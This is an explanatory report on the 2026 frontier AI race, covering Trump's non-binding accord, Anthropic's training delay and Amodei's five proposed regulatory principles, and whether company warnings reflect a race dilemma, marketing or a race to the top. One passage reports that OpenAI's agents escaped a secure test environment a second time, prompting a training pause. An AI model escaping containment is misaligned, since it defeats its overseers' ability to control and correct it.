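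Trump's AI accord doesn't specify an auditor or testing methods, so each company can choose its own, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor. The accord also isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

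The accord doesn't limit speed, so the race continues in Gan's model. At the signing, Trump still described a race that only one side could win, saying, "You're probably not going to have a second place."

### What the companies did next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A Google executive had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

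These releases show that the statements of September 12 didn't lead to any obvious slowdown in products. They don't prove that the companies ignored their own warnings. The companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September, and Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time for safety, without halting technical progress.

Fortune reported that OpenAI stopped training for a second time in late September, after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons.

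Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, describes what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had postponed its next model's main training and moved staff to safety work, and it was holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay. Small-scale research continued, and the company would extend the delay if its security and alignment work weren't good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

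The essay also asks for laws based on five principles:

- Companies would assess risks before they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models, and authorities could block those that posed unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to employees'.
- After training a much stronger model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.
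- Authorities could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities.

Of these, the waiting period is the most like a speed limit. Even if AI became able to design and train its successor in a day, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, while Anthropic's trial period of 14 days would allow up to 24. The rule would have the greatest effect when research was fastest. Companies could keep working with their older models during the wait, and might try to split a large improvement into several small ones that didn't trigger the rule.

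### Cases of holding back alone

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had accepted a longer delay, holding back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This delay would be hard to explain if every developer were in a strict prisoner's dilemma, had only two speeds to choose from and cared only about winning.

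It is easier to explain if Anthropic had a lead and could give up some of it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer well ahead of its rivals can take some precautions and still win the race, and Anthropic promises something similar in its own policy. OpenAI's two training pauses fit a different explanation, because both followed escapes that had shown the company a specific danger. OpenAI also had to worry about its reputation and further damage to other companies.

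Both explanations fit the November postponement less well. Amodei said it didn't follow an incident, and he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. If he is right about how close they are, Anthropic took a real competitive risk. But how much it gave up is uncertain, because better security also protects its own secrets and engineers may have used the time to improve the next model's data and training methods.

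Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who could check such dates in future if the company lets them publish their findings.

### A trap, a sales pitch or a race to the top

The companies behave partly as one would expect of rivals who fear the danger but can't escape the race alone. They repeatedly offer to slow down if others do, and they have written the same condition into their policies. The employees' statement supports this reading because people at several competing companies signed it. Coxon's resignation also supports it, because he no longer worked for Anthropic when he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives expressed the same fears in private.

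Some of the companies' conduct on regulation doesn't fit the race dilemma, since a company that wanted to escape the race should welcome rules that bind its rivals as well as itself. Axios reported that New York legislator Alex Bores had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden many state laws and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei took a stronger position in his November essay, asking Congress to let states go further in most areas and to give authorities the power to stop dangerous models.

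Self-interest could explain the calls for regulation as well as the resistance to it. Limits that slow everyone equally would help the leaders stay ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI company Argil, argued that regulating frontier developers would let incumbents write the rules and keep out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reported. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt, but any that tried to catch up would have to comply.

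The timing of Amodei's essays has made investors and critics suspicious. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had already filed confidential papers for a share sale when he published the first. The company's shares began trading on November 19, and they rose about 7 percent on the morning his second essay came out, 11 days later. Tech Trenches, which treats that essay largely as marketing, acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares the same day, so nobody can tell how much the essay contributed to the rise.

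The marketing explanation doesn't fit the order of events well. Anthropic disclosed the training delay to investors on October 26, before the share sale, and listed it as a business risk, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such disclosures, so the delay was probably real, though Anthropic may have announced it partly for publicity. The sale also doesn't explain why employees of other companies signed the July statement.

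Amodei gives a more hopeful account, in which companies compete on safety and raise each other's standards. The best evidence for this "race to the top" comes from the early safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and some companies added filters against biological weapons like Anthropic's. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators came even faster. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish safety frameworks.

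Companies have copied each other's cheaper safety measures more readily than their delays. Anthropic described the cost of its safeguards against biological misuse as reasonable, and using evaluators needn't slow a company down. Google didn't hold back its Gemini 4 models in response to the first essay or the delay of Mythos. Similarly, Anthropic promises in its own policy to try to match a rival's better safeguard only if the cost is similar or lower, and not necessarily to delay for it. It's too soon to know whether any rival will copy the November postponement.

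Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that this encourages its rivals to run both races too. He thinks this isn't worth it if the safety practices at the "top" are still far from adequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can lead by example without being first. Amodei's critic Nathan Calvin has collected signs that Anthropic still wants to be first, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".
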